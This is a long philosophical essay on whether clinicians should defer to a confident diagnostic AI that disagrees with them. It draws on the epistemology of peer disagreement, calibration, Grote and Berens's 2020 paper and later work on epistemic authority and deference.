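# Should clinicians defer to a diagnostic AI system when both are confident and they disagree?

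## The disagreement and the ideas needed to judge it

Diagnostic AI systems are programs that take in a patient's images, test results or notes and return a diagnosis, often with a probability. The doctor using one usually has her own diagnosis, and sometimes the two conflict, which means at least one is wrong. Suppose a dermatologist examines a dark, slightly raised lesion on a man's shoulder. She diagnoses a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and puts the probability at 0.9. The program analyses a photograph of the same lesion and returns melanoma, a cancer that can spread and kill, also at 0.9.

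Confidence, in this sense, is the probability from 0 to 1 that a clinician or a system attaches to a diagnosis. In a confident disagreement, the two give different diagnoses with high and similar confidence. *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) discusses a case in dermatology. Such cases are hard because the two confidence levels are alike. An undecided doctor has an obvious use for advice, but this dermatologist has already reached a diagnosis on what seem to her good grounds, and the program's 0.9 confidence in melanoma is no higher than her confidence in her own diagnosis. The question is whether she should become more confident that it is melanoma, by how much, and what she would need to know about the program to decide.

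### What the systems report

Most programs that read skin photographs, X-rays or retinal scans are image classifiers. Developers train a classifier on thousands of images, each labeled with an answer, and adjust its internal settings until its outputs come close to those answers. For a new image, the classifier typically computes a raw score for each disease on its list, then rescales the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Although these numbers look like probabilities, the rescaling doesn't guarantee that they match how often the classifier is right. Developers who want them to match have to test the classifier on cases not used in training and correct the numbers afterwards.

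How much of this doctors see depends on the product. In *Redefining intelligence*, a study of health professionals who work with algorithms, a Dutch dermatologist shows the researcher a mole classifier that displays a risk percentage beside a photograph of the mole. The percentage is low, which he takes as confirming his own view that the mole is harmless. The researcher asks him at what percentage the risk is high enough to operate. The score alone cannot settle that, because somebody has to choose a cut-off. Other products build the cut-off in and show no number. One is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Holm's lecture *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (which has the same title as Grote and Berens's paper) describes its two possible results, which are to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.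 A doctor who disagrees with a result like that has no reported confidence to weigh against her own.

Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, read a patient's written history and test results, and often images, and write a diagnosis with reasons. A model may state its confidence in the text, for example as "90% likely". Developers can also estimate confidence from the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or by running the same case many times and counting how often the same diagnosis comes back. These methods can give different figures for the same patient. The written reasons make the diagnosis easier to challenge, but they may not describe how the model reached it. The doctor therefore still faces opacity, the inability of users to see how a system reached its output.

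### Calibration and accuracy

A confidence score, whatever its source, can be taken at face value if the system is calibrated. This means that the system's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 are correct. The invented figures below show two systems that each gave 100 answers at each of three confidence levels.

| Reported confidence | Correct answers out of 100, calibrated system | Correct answers out of 100, overconfident system |
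|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 71 |

When the overconfident system reports 0.9 confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. So even if the dermatologist and her program state the same confidence, they may not be equally likely to be right. Somebody would have to check how often each has been right at that level of confidence, and the dermatologist's record may never have been checked this way.

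A system can be well calibrated but poor at diagnosis. If one in ten of the lesions that reach a clinic is a melanoma, a program that returns 0.1 for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell melanomas from harmless lesions. Researchers measure this skill by sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. Lowering the cut-off for calling a lesion suspicious raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the system catches more melanomas but also sends more people with harmless moles for surgery.

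To calculate either figure, researchers need a reference standard, which is the test or follow-up they take as the truth. One example is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. The training labels, which are the answers the system learned from, may come from a different source. A classifier trained with biopsy results as labels learns to predict what a pathologist would find, while one trained with dermatologists' opinions as labels learns to predict what dermatologists would say, including their mistakes. According to *Transformative Potential of AI in Healthcare*, systems often replicate the decision-making of the professionals who trained them and may take over their biases.

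Measured accuracy also depends on which patients researchers test. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* reports that by 2019 classifiers could tell benign from malignant moles about as accurately as board-certified dermatologists, but did worse on skin of colour because the open image collections used in training came mostly from fair-skinned patients. The man's skin colour therefore affects how much a clinician should trust the program's 0.9.

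### The restaurant bill

Philosophers asked what equally good judges should do when they disagree before anyone applied the question to software. The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Christensen works out the shares in his head and becomes highly confident that each person owes $43. His friend does the same and becomes highly confident that each owes $45. The two have done this for years. They usually agree, and when they don't, she is right as often as he is. Neither is tired, neither has had more wine, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks he should clearly become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks he should end up about equally confident in the two figures, though he finds this a little less clear.

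The friend is Christensen's epistemic peer: someone judged, before the disagreement, to be about as likely as oneself to be right on the question. The Equal Weight View holds that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) breaks this view into separate claims: a peer's dissent gives one a reason to think oneself mistaken; this reason is as strong as the reason one's own opinion provides on the other side; and any grounds for discounting the peer must be independent of the dispute. Christensen may therefore discount his friend's answer because she has had too much to drink, but not because it differs from his own answer of $43.

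If one person has 0.7 confidence in a claim and a peer has 0.3, both should move to 0.5. They average their confidence, not their answers, so the diners should not conclude that the shares are $44. If the dermatologist treats the program as a peer, and the lesion must be one thing or the other, her 0.1 for melanoma and the program's 0.9 also meet at 0.5. The result changes if both could be wrong. The encyclopedia describes two students who, when their answers to a maths problem differ, have each been right 40% of the time and both wrong the other 20%. Equal weight then means 0.4 confidence in each answer and 0.2 that both are wrong. The example also shows why a good overall record can mislead. A doctor and a program may each be right in 90% of all cases, but they can't both be right in 90% of the cases where they disagree.

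Equal weight does not require taking every answer seriously. In a variant of Christensen's example, the friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks he can then almost ignore her answer, because he can check it against the total, which no share can exceed. That check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he has no reason to think she has made it. A dermatologist who can see that the "lesion" in the photograph is a fleck of ink is in the same position. High confidence alone would not be enough, because a disagreement can still greatly reduce it. Someone who puts the chance that a friend's lottery ticket has won at one in a million should still become much less sure that it lost if the friend adds up the digits and gets the winning number.

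Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the best-known argument for equal weight. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other becomes just as confident that Horse B did. Suppose the first friend may reasonably stay 70% sure that she is right. Then she has gained some evidence that she is the better judge. If she stays 70% sure of her own answer in each of a long series of disputed races, she will become extremely confident that she has the better record, without ever looking up a result. Elga finds this absurd, even if she has in fact judged the races better. Similarly, a dermatologist who settles every disagreement with a diagnostic program in her own favour will eventually conclude that the program is poor, even if she has never sent a biopsy to check.

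The opposing position, the Steadfast View, holds that one may reasonably keep one's own judgement when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly (2006) defends it in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* by denying that the two parties remain equally placed. He grants that they are level before the evidence comes in, but argues that afterwards one has weighed it well and the other has not, and that this difference should matter. The party who weighed it well need not claim to be the better judge in general, only to have judged better this time, just as one of two equally strong chess players can win a particular game. Which party is being reasonable then typically depends on who has read the evidence correctly, though Kelly admits that this can be hard to tell from inside the dispute.

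He also imagines a tyrant who kills everyone who holds one of the two positions. The disagreement would vanish, but the case for each position would be exactly as strong as before. He concludes that what matters is the reasons for each position, and that counting who actually holds it adds nothing.

Christensen answers the point about symmetry by asking, before any disagreement arises, who would be more likely to be wrong. Two forecasters with equal records who are about to study the same data should both say that, if they end up disagreeing, each is equally likely to have made the mistake. Each also knows beforehand that her own reasoning will feel convincing if they disagree, so when it does, she learns nothing new about who made the mistake. Much of the dispute is about whether a person may use her own assessment of the evidence to decide who has misjudged it, or must set that assessment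 aside first.

*Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly's sequel, departs from his first paper in some respects. It places the possible views on a spectrum from equal weight to no weight and proposes another, the Total Evidence View. Kelly still rejects equal weight, but he thinks it obvious that two people whose equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees should each stop believing their own reading. His examples of human peers are jurors, forecasters and philosophers. A melanoma classifier that returns only a score looks more like a thermometer, while a language model that gives reasons for its diagnosis looks, at least on the surface, more like a juror.

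Whether a program can be a peer depends on the definition. Elga defines a peer as someone you expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree, and a program can meet that standard. Kelly's stricter definition requires equal familiarity with the evidence and equal virtues, such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. A dermatologist who has touched the lesion and questioned the patient has evidence that a classifier with only the photograph lacks. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that one can apply the notion of such virtues to an AI system without misclassifying it. Often the doctor will also have no idea how good the program is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may not change much, since someone with no reason to think either party better placed is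 in about the same position, when deciding what to believe, as someone who has found a peer.

### Deferring, shifting partway, and acting

Full deference means adopting the system's diagnosis. A partial shift means moving one's confidence only part of the way toward it. If the dermatologist starts at 0.1 for melanoma and the program is at 0.9, full deference takes her to 0.9, while a partial shift might take her to 0.3 or 0.5. Equal weight, which would put her at 0.5, is only one possible partial shift, so someone who rejects it may still think she should move a little. Christensen described a partial shift of his own in an interview with 3:16 AM. He said he is significantly less confident in conciliationism, the family of views that require some movement toward a disagreeing peer, than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He also suspects that he has moved less than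 the view demands.

Elga gives complete deference an exact form. To treat an advisor as an expert is to satisfy

P(H | the advisor has probability function P′) = P′(H)

for every claim H in the advisor's field. P is one's own probability, and the left-hand side is one's probability for H on learning what the advisor thinks. If the weather forecaster says 60% for rain, one's own figure becomes 60%, and the same goes for anything else she might say about the weather. Sometimes, though, one knows something that the advisor does not. In that case, Elga says, one should treat her as a "guru" and believe what she would believe if she had the extra information. The dermatologist may know that the lesion has not changed in twenty years. If she defers to the program in this way, she should ask what it would return given that fact, which is awkward if the program has no place to enter it.

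Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. For example, nobody would defer to a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. For the ordinary case, he separates the question of how good the advisor's judgement is from the question of how to respond to her opinion given that assessment. He answers only the second. He calls the first "huge, difficult, and domain-specific", and it may well be the harder one for a doctor with an unfamiliar program. He also says that equal weight does not generally mean averaging two people's probabilities, so the midpoint of 0.5 is best read as a result for simple cases.

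Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma coined the term "the deference approach" in 2026 to describe earlier positions. They apply it to Bjerring and Busch's view that a doctor's epistemic obligation is to align her verdict with that of a superior system, and to Grote and Berens's milder position.

All of this concerns what to believe, but the man with the lesion also needs a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the example of Laksha, a doctor who has to choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues all think it's a close call. She can suspend judgement about which option is best, but if she keeps investigating for days, she has in effect decided against surgery for those days.

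A clinician can act on a program's diagnosis without becoming more confident in it. A dermatologist who remains 90% confident that a growth is harmless still leaves up to a 10% chance of melanoma. A biopsy causes a small wound and some worry, while a missed melanoma may be fatal, so she may well do the biopsy even if the program hasn't changed her confidence. In other cases, the right treatment depends on whether the clinician changes her confidence. Christensen imagines two doctors in one practice with a gravely ill patient whose symptoms have two possible explanations, A and B. One doctor puts A at 65% and B at 35%, and the other puts A at 35% and B at 65%. The treatment for A is excruciating. If A is 65% likely, that treatment gives the better chance of saving the patient, and the first doctor should prescribe it. If A is 50% likely and the treatments are otherwise on a par, it causes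 great pain without improving his chances. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to grant that the evidence supports her colleague's figure just as well as hers and then order the painful treatment based on her own.

Responsibility for the result is another question. A doctor who weighs the program's output sensibly and chooses a defensible treatment may still have to answer to the patient for a bad outcome, and the program cannot do that for her.

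## Grote and Berens's argument

*On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* appeared in 2020, after several prominent studies had reported systems that read retinal photographs or skin lesions about as well as specialists. Many people concluded that adding such a system to a clinic would simply improve its diagnoses. Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, and Berens, who wrote the paper's section on machine learning, accept that a system may make diagnoses more accurate. But the clinician then has to judge how far to rely on a particular answer, and they argue that the difficulty of doing so affects how she treats patients and whom people blame when things go wrong.

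Grote and Berens accept that doctors may not diagnose well enough without help. They cite estimates from the US National Academy of Sciences that about 5% of American adults who seek medical advice suffer a diagnostic error, and that such errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. They also think the comparisons with specialists overstated how well the systems perform relative to doctors. In one study of skin cancer, dermatologists had to judge photographs quickly. In a clinic, they would probably have used other evidence too, and could have revised their first diagnosis.

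### The 0.8 case

In Grote and Berens's example, a clinician and an AI system assess the evidence about a patient's skin disease. The clinician concludes that the patient has disease x, with a confidence of 0.8, but the system reports disease y with similar confidence. Grote and Berens ask how much weight she should give to the system's answer. They also ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior would be right to be angry because the system has already provided a clear diagnosis.

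They think she can do very little to resolve the disagreement on epistemic grounds, which here means by considering evidence and reliability alone. Their argument has four steps:

1. The clinician and the system are both experts of a sort, but they trained differently and reason differently.
2. She cannot find out why the system chose y.
3. Her 0.8 and the system's 0.8 may not mean the same thing, so she cannot easily combine them.
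4. The two main philosophical views about disagreement between peers give her opposite advice.

To explain why the system's reasons are inaccessible, they use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's classification of three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system's workings secret, users may lack the technical training to understand them, or the mathematics may take a form that humans cannot follow even with full disclosure and good training. Regulators could deal with secrecy, and better education could deal with lack of training, but Grote and Berens think that neither would remove the mathematical kind of opacity, because it comes from the way deep neural networks work. These networks pass an image through many layers of simple calculations, governed by a very large number of adjustable values. In 2020 the best help available was a map of the parts of the image that mattered most to the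 output. Such a map might highlight the edge of a lesion without showing what about the edge led the system to y.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives an example of what can go wrong. Researchers examined systems that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, and found that many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who knew that a diagnosis was based on shoulder position could ignore it, but if she sees only the diagnosis and a score, she cannot distinguish it from a sound diagnosis.

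One objection is that doctors are opaque too. Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) discusses a version of this objection by the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody fully understands, such as lithium, and that a clinician's reasoning is often inaccessible to others. London would rather have developers demonstrate that a system is accurate than explain how it works. Funer replies that patients and colleagues can at least question a doctor about her reasons and check whether they are plausible. They can't do this with an image classifier that returns a score. The difference is less clear with a language model, which will answer questions about its diagnosis, whether or not the answers are accurate.

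The two confidence scores do not mean the same thing, even though they use the same scale. Grote and Berens note that researchers had found many deep neural networks to be overconfident, and that the confidence people report can differ substantially from a mathematical probability. A clinician's 0.8 might correspond to being right 75% of the time and the system's to 60%, or the other way round. Newer systems have not clearly solved this problem. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported on a study in which language models tended to "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where clinicians would have kept several diagnoses open. This finding is not a measure of the models' calibration, but it also suggests overconfidence.

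According to Grote and Berens, the clinician must either keep her diagnosis or defer to the system. They consider merging the two judgements "almost impossible". On their reading of the philosophical views, the Equal Weight View makes deferring the most reasonable choice, because a peer's disagreement should lower her confidence in her own answer. The Steadfast View allows her to keep her diagnosis, because it privileges a person's own beliefs. They do not try to settle which view is right, and they call the result a stalemate.

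### A reason to defer, and why it falls short

They offer one consideration that might break the tie. The system's developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several expert clinicians, so its diagnosis reflects their judgement, while the clinician has only her own. Grote and Berens say that on this ground "it might be argued" that deferring is reasonable, "especially for a novice". A trainee who disagrees with a system built on the opinions of twenty dermatologists is in a similar position to one who disagrees with all twenty. The argument is weaker for a dermatologist with thirty years' experience, who could have been one of the twenty.

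They then test deference against a principle from Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher who works on testimony, meaning the beliefs people form because someone told them something. As they state it, a person should accept a claim on trust only if both of these conditions hold:

- The source is so well placed on the question that its claim almost certainly counts as knowledge, and is better placed than the person herself.
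- The person recognises that the source is better placed, and is not aware of any contrary evidence.

Grote and Berens focus on whether the clinician can recognise that the system is better placed than she is to make the diagnosis. They think she currently has no feasible way to assess how well placed it is, because it is opaque and tends to be overconfident. They conclude that a decision to defer "lacks proper epistemic support", while admitting that the point about expert opinions still makes deferring tempting.

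Human colleagues are easier to assess. A novice has good grounds for thinking that an acclaimed specialist in the relevant field knows better, and she can also argue with the specialist. Grote and Berens cite the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people are bad at evaluating their own arguments when they reason alone but good at finding mistakes in other people's. Two doctors who talk through a disagreement are therefore likely to reach a more reliable diagnosis. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that doctors learn to explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's blind spots, while an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to them. Grote and Berens are less definite, and think that such an exchange with a system was not feasible in 2020 but might become so.

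Fricker's principle supports a stronger conclusion than Grote and Berens draw from it. The clinician in their example has contrary evidence, whatever led her to assign x a probability of 0.8, so she fails the second condition however much she knows about the system. A calibrated system that reports 0.8 is wrong one time in five, so its claim does not "almost certainly" count as knowledge either. The principle is therefore a good argument against full deference in almost any confident disagreement. It does not apply to a partial shift, because a person can become somewhat more confident in y without accepting y on trust.

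It is also disputed whether a clinician's reliance on a system should be called trust. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes Hatherley's view that people can rely on an algorithm, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it, because it has no commitments to break. It also describes a reply by Ferrario and colleagues, who define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while checking less closely whatever makes it reliable. On that definition, the clinician in the 0.8 case has to decide how much checking she can safely give up, and Grote and Berens argue that she has no good way to tell.

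### Blame and defensive medicine

The ethical half of the paper starts from clinicians' obligation to justify what they do. Suppose the clinician knows that the system is generally accurate but not why it produced y. If she defers, she can defend her decision by citing that accuracy. If she keeps x and is wrong, people may accuse her of irresponsibly ignoring the evidence. Grote and Berens expect this to push clinicians toward defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them from blame over what is best for the patient.

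To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose that after considering the system's answer, the clinician still thinks x is 60% likely and y 40%. Suppose also that she expects three times as much blame for a mistake made against the system's advice as for one made with it. If she keeps x, her expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If she follows the system, it is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she protects herself by choosing the diagnosis she thinks less likely. At that ratio of blame, keeping her own diagnosis is safer for her only if she is more than 75% confident in it.

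So a clinician can defer to a system without believing it, and a hospital cannot infer that she was convinced just because she followed the system's advice. Grote and Berens also worry that she may start to read the evidence in a way that confirms the system's diagnosis, particularly when she has no time to reassess it carefully. They warn that working with such systems could encourage dogmatism or gullibility. Their argument assumes that people blame a doctor more for overriding a system than for following it. Researchers have since begun to test this assumption on mock jurors.

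A patient who isn't told how confident a diagnosis is, or what it rests on, may also be poorly equipped to consent to treatment. Grote and Berens build on the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, who fears a return to paternalism in the form of "computer knows best". For instance, a system that ranks treatments by how long they prolong life relies on a value judgment that a patient might not share if she cares more about avoiding suffering.

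If the system's advice is wrong, it may be hard to say who should be held responsible. Grote and Berens give the example of IBM's Watson for cancer care, which made many erroneous treatment recommendations, and they attribute these errors to its training on a small number of synthetic cases. The clinician made the final decision, but the company built the system, and the hospital may have pressed her to use it. Each contributed to the harm, and none seems fully to blame. Some writers propose shared or collective responsibility, but Grote and Berens say it is unclear how the law could apply these ideas.

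### Problems with the argument

The weakest step is the one from the Equal Weight View to deferring. Suppose the clinician gives diagnosis x a probability of 0.8 and diagnosis y 0.1, the system gives the reverse, and each leaves 0.1 for all other diagnoses. Averaging gives x and y 0.45 each. The Equal Weight View therefore leaves the clinician undecided, with no reason to prefer the system's diagnosis to her own. She then has good reason to look for more evidence, which may well mean waking her superior if the decision can't wait until morning.

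Grote and Berens could reply that the clinician shouldn't average two numbers that mean different things. But if she doesn't know what the system's 0.8 means, she has no more reason to adopt its diagnosis than to average its score with hers. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), Grote and Geoff Keeling later suggested merging the two judgements by adding the clinician's probabilities for each possible diagnosis to the system's and rescaling the totals so that they sum to 1. The result is only as good as the probabilities that go in, so the clinician would still need to know what the scores mean.

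The paper's Steadfast View is also simpler than the one Kelly defends, under which only the party who weighed the evidence well may stand firm. The clinician cannot be sure that she is that party. Under both views in the stalemate, then, she has to do more than choose between keeping x and adopting y.

Grote and Berens concede that if clinician and system were both well calibrated, the optimal decision rule would be clear. The clinician would then know what to do even if the system were just as opaque. So opacity affects what she should believe mainly by making reliability harder to check. Separately, it affects what she can tell the patient. Grote published a commentary on the subject in 2021, *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don’t know*.

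Even so, calibration would not settle their example. If the system reported 0.95 and the clinician had 0.6, she could at least lean toward the system. But both are at 0.8, so she would need to know how often each is right when they disagree, which she cannot infer from good calibration across all patients.

The argument from expert opinions has a different weakness, because a system that learns from experts' labels also learns their mistakes. Testing may not reveal these mistakes if the same kind of experts also supply the reference standard. Suppose a panel of experts choosing between two diagnoses is right in 85% of cases, and the system agrees with the panel in 90%. The system's accuracy could be anywhere from 75%, if it disagrees only where the panel is right, to 95%, if it disagrees only where the panel is wrong. A clinician who knows only the agreement rate can't tell where in that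 range the system lies. The argument also doesn't apply to a system whose labels came from biopsies, although such a system might deserve more weight.

Training labels reflect definitions of disease as well as errors. Grote and Berens point out that hospitals, countries and regions may define a disease differently, especially in mental health, and that a system trained in one place applies that place's definitions elsewhere without making them explicit. A clinician and a system could therefore sometimes disagree confidently because they are using different definitions, even if neither has misread the patient. Evidence about accuracy would not show which definition to use.

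### Did they recommend deferring?

Pozzi and colleagues cite the paper in their introduction for the view that clinicians should defer to the system's suggested course of action, and later call its position a milder version of that view. In support, they quote the sentence about expert opinions, introducing it with "Grote and Berens argue". But they leave out "It might be argued" at the start and "especially for a novice" at the end, so a tentative suggestion, mainly about beginners, reads as a general recommendation.

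Some of the critics' objections to deference already appear in Grote and Berens's paper. The critics say that claims about the accuracy of medical AI are often inflated, and they warn of over-reliance. Grote and Berens had already complained that the comparisons with dermatologists were unrealistic and warned of gullibility. These objections are better suited to Bjerring and Busch's view, which does call for deference on epistemic grounds.

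Funer reads the same passage as describing an "epistemic stalemate". He says the clinician may keep her belief, abandon it or adjust it, which is one more option than Grote and Berens give her, but he thinks she cannot choose among these on the basis of reasons while the system's reasons stay hidden. He adds that if she adopts an output she can't interpret, she loses her epistemic authority on that question, because her knowledge and experience no longer help her explain the answer. His reading comes close to advising her not to defer.

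Funer's reading fits the text better. Grote and Berens say they do not intend to settle the philosophical dispute, find that deference lacks support, and spend much of the paper on the harm it could do. But they are partly responsible for the confusion, because a hurried reader could easily think they recommend deference when they are only describing the temptation to defer. They write that the Equal Weight View makes deferring the most reasonable choice, which it does not, and they still call deference compelling after arguing that it is unsupported.

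### How the view developed

In Grote and Berens's 2020 argument, novices had the best reason to defer. But Grote (2021), in *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, cites studies in which novices in particular tended to adopt the system's diagnosis even when their own was different, and warns that this may mislead them when the system is wrong and make it harder for them to become experts. Both claims can be true, because a trainee who always follows a good system may make fewer mistakes this year but gets less practice at forming her own diagnoses, a skill she will need to notice when the system fails.

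In the same article, Grote says that explanations should let doctors challenge a system by finding errors in its reasoning. He proposes judging explanations by whether doctors who use them diagnose better than either doctors or systems working alone. This test is stricter than asking whether doctors find an explanation helpful, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make their diagnoses worse.

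Grote and Berens returned to the problem in *How competitors become collaborators* (2022), where they discuss four causes of over-reliance: false expectations, miscalibrated uncertainty, the lack of explanations, and the social and technical setting in which clinicians use the system. They also argue that both clinicians and systems will have to adjust for collaboration to succeed.

Grote and Keeling go further and question whether the system should act as a peer at all. They find the arrangement partly unattractive because wrong advice misleads clinicians, even though studies show that clinicians and systems together can be more accurate than clinicians alone. In one alternative they describe, the system checks the clinician's diagnosis after she has made it and flags it only if it is missing from the system's own list of plausible diagnoses. In the 0.8 case, the system would not flag x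 as long as x was on its list. The clinician would face fewer disagreements, but might never learn that the system assigned y a higher probability.

By 2023, Grote was distinguishing systems that are roughly as accurate as clinicians, such as one that acts as a second reader of mammograms, from systems that are vastly better, such as those that predict kidney failure from many variables in a patient's records. The philosophical debate about disagreement between peers applies only to the first group. He argues that opacity is a problem in both groups, because clinicians cannot tell when to override a system if they don't know whether its predictions rest on medically sensible factors. He favours systems designed to be interpretable from the start over explanations added afterwards.

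*Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* (2023) is the later paper that deals most directly with the clinician's uncertainty. Besides the opacity of individual decisions, it identifies three sources of doubt: nobody yet adequately understands the theory behind deep learning, the models have vulnerabilities of their own, and the medical data used to train them may be poor. Grote and Berens set out what a strategy for reducing this uncertainty must achieve for machine learning to benefit patients. As in 2020, they call the system's output "algorithmic evidence", and they say the clinician has to evaluate how trustworthy it is when she makes a diagnosis.

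## Is the system an authority, an expert or a piece of evidence?

Grote and Berens call a system's output "algorithmic evidence", but a doctor doesn't use all evidence in the same way. She weighs a blood-pressure reading against everything else she knows about the patient, whereas she may simply adopt a leading specialist's answer about a rare disease. The specialist is an epistemic authority, a source whose word on a subject gives others reason to believe it, on some accounts in place of their own reasoning. If the skin program's word replaces the dermatologist's reasoning in this way, she should believe that the lesion is a melanoma and disregard whatever made her 90% confident that it was a harmless growth. She should weigh the program's output against those reasons if it is just one more item of evidence.

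### The duty to follow a better source

The strongest case for full deference comes from Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that a practitioner who knows of a source more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it. Their example is a general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan. He should adopt the opinion of a specialist in reading such scans, because she surpasses him in all three respects. By the same reasoning, if a system outperforms the specialist in those respects, she should adopt its verdicts.

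Bjerring and Busch write about systems they expect to arrive and don't claim that current ones are good enough. In one study they cite, a program correctly distinguished recurrent brain tumours from radiotherapy damage in 12 of 15 cases, while two expert neuroradiologists managed 7 and 8. Fifteen cases are far too few to establish a duty to defer. Bjerring and Busch complain that results in this field are hard to reproduce, that it has no standard measures of performance, and that nobody requires developers to publish their systems' failures. They then assume, for the sake of argument, that these problems are solved.

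The duty holds only if everything else is equal. In a footnote, they suggest that a doctor might have an excuse for departing from a superior system's advice if medical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody can encode in a program. They don't pursue the idea, and it seems hard to defend. If her know-how makes her right more often than the system in some kinds of case, the system isn't the better source there, and she needs no excuse. If it doesn't, it's hard to see why it should excuse her.

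The argument holds only if the practitioner knows that the system is better. The general practitioner in the example also has no view of his own to give up. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that doctors consult a colleague when they are in serious doubt, whereas an algorithm produces an assessment of every case. The dermatologist isn't in doubt. The duty would bind her only if she knew that the program does better than she does in cases where she is confident and it disagrees, and a better overall record doesn't show that. The argument works better as a guide to policy. If a hospital had to let either the program or its dermatologists decide every case alone, it should choose the option whose mistakes do less harm.

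### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Bjerring and Busch say little about what becomes of the doctor's own reasons once she has aligned her verdict with the system's. For human authorities, the philosophers Linda Zagzebski and Arnon Keren hold that the authority's word replaces one's own reasons, a view known as preemptionism. Suppose a cardiologist tells a man that his chest pain is harmless. On this view, he shouldn't weigh her opinion alongside his own reasons for fearing a heart attack. He may remember those reasons, but they should no longer affect what he believes.

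Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether AI systems could have this kind of authority. He starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which a source is an authority for a person in some field if it is in a substantially better position there than she is, it can help her reach goals such as true beliefs, it is prepared to do so, and she correctly believes this about it. A program could therefore be an authority for a trainee but not for her consultant. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify, provided that authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs or intending to communicate them.

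His next step is the track-record argument, which he traces to Joseph Raz and Zagzebski. If a source is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own judgement risks lowering your accuracy.

Some invented figures show how far this argument goes. Suppose every lesion is either a melanoma or harmless, the program is right about 90 lesions in 100 and the dermatologist about 80, and they disagree about 26. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the program is right in 18 and she is right in 8. If she overrides the program at random, she will usually replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. She does better by always following it, which gives her 90 correct diagnoses. But suppose that in 6 of the 26 disagreements she has information the program lacked, from feeling the lesion or learning about its history, and that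 she is right in 5 of those 6. If she overrides the program only in those cases, she gains 5 correct diagnoses and loses 1, for a total of 94.

So the track-record argument is sound against a doctor who overrides the program indiscriminately, but not against one who can tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right. Her confidence might be a sign of those cases, or it might only be overconfidence, and she would need a record of past disagreements to find out.

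Developers often report a system's AUROC, which is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Systems that screen for diabetic eye disease reach between 0.959 and 0.974 in real-world use. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* objects that such a figure does not establish whether the system has classified a particular patient correctly. That is strictly true, but it is equally true of the doctor's own record, and a record on similar patients is still the natural starting point for judging a single case.

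The same article makes a stronger argument against a general policy of deference. Radiologists mostly make different mistakes from one another, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake across a group of patients who were scarce in its training data, in every hospital that uses it. If hospitals required full deference, fewer people would be in a position to notice these mistakes.

Lange himself rejects preemptionism for AI, on three grounds. First, an authority may not have considered all of a user's reasons, and a system's impressive record can lead users to assume that it has. Second, preemption can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and he thinks this is harder to detect with AI, which shows no hesitation or self-doubt. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an opaque system's verdict gets no new reasons, so she depends on the system without understanding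 the case.

The first objection is the most serious for the dermatologist, because she knows the program had only a photograph. The second applies only partly in a clinic. A score of 0.55 from a calibrated classifier is a clear enough sign of doubt, although a classifier that returns 0.9 for everything gives no such sign. The third identifies a real loss, but of understanding rather than accuracy, and a patient with a melanoma might gladly accept it.

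In place of preemption, Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which a system's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. (It is a relative of Kelly's Total Evidence View, applied to authorities instead of peers.) He turns it into a rule: the user should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if any of the following holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
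- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

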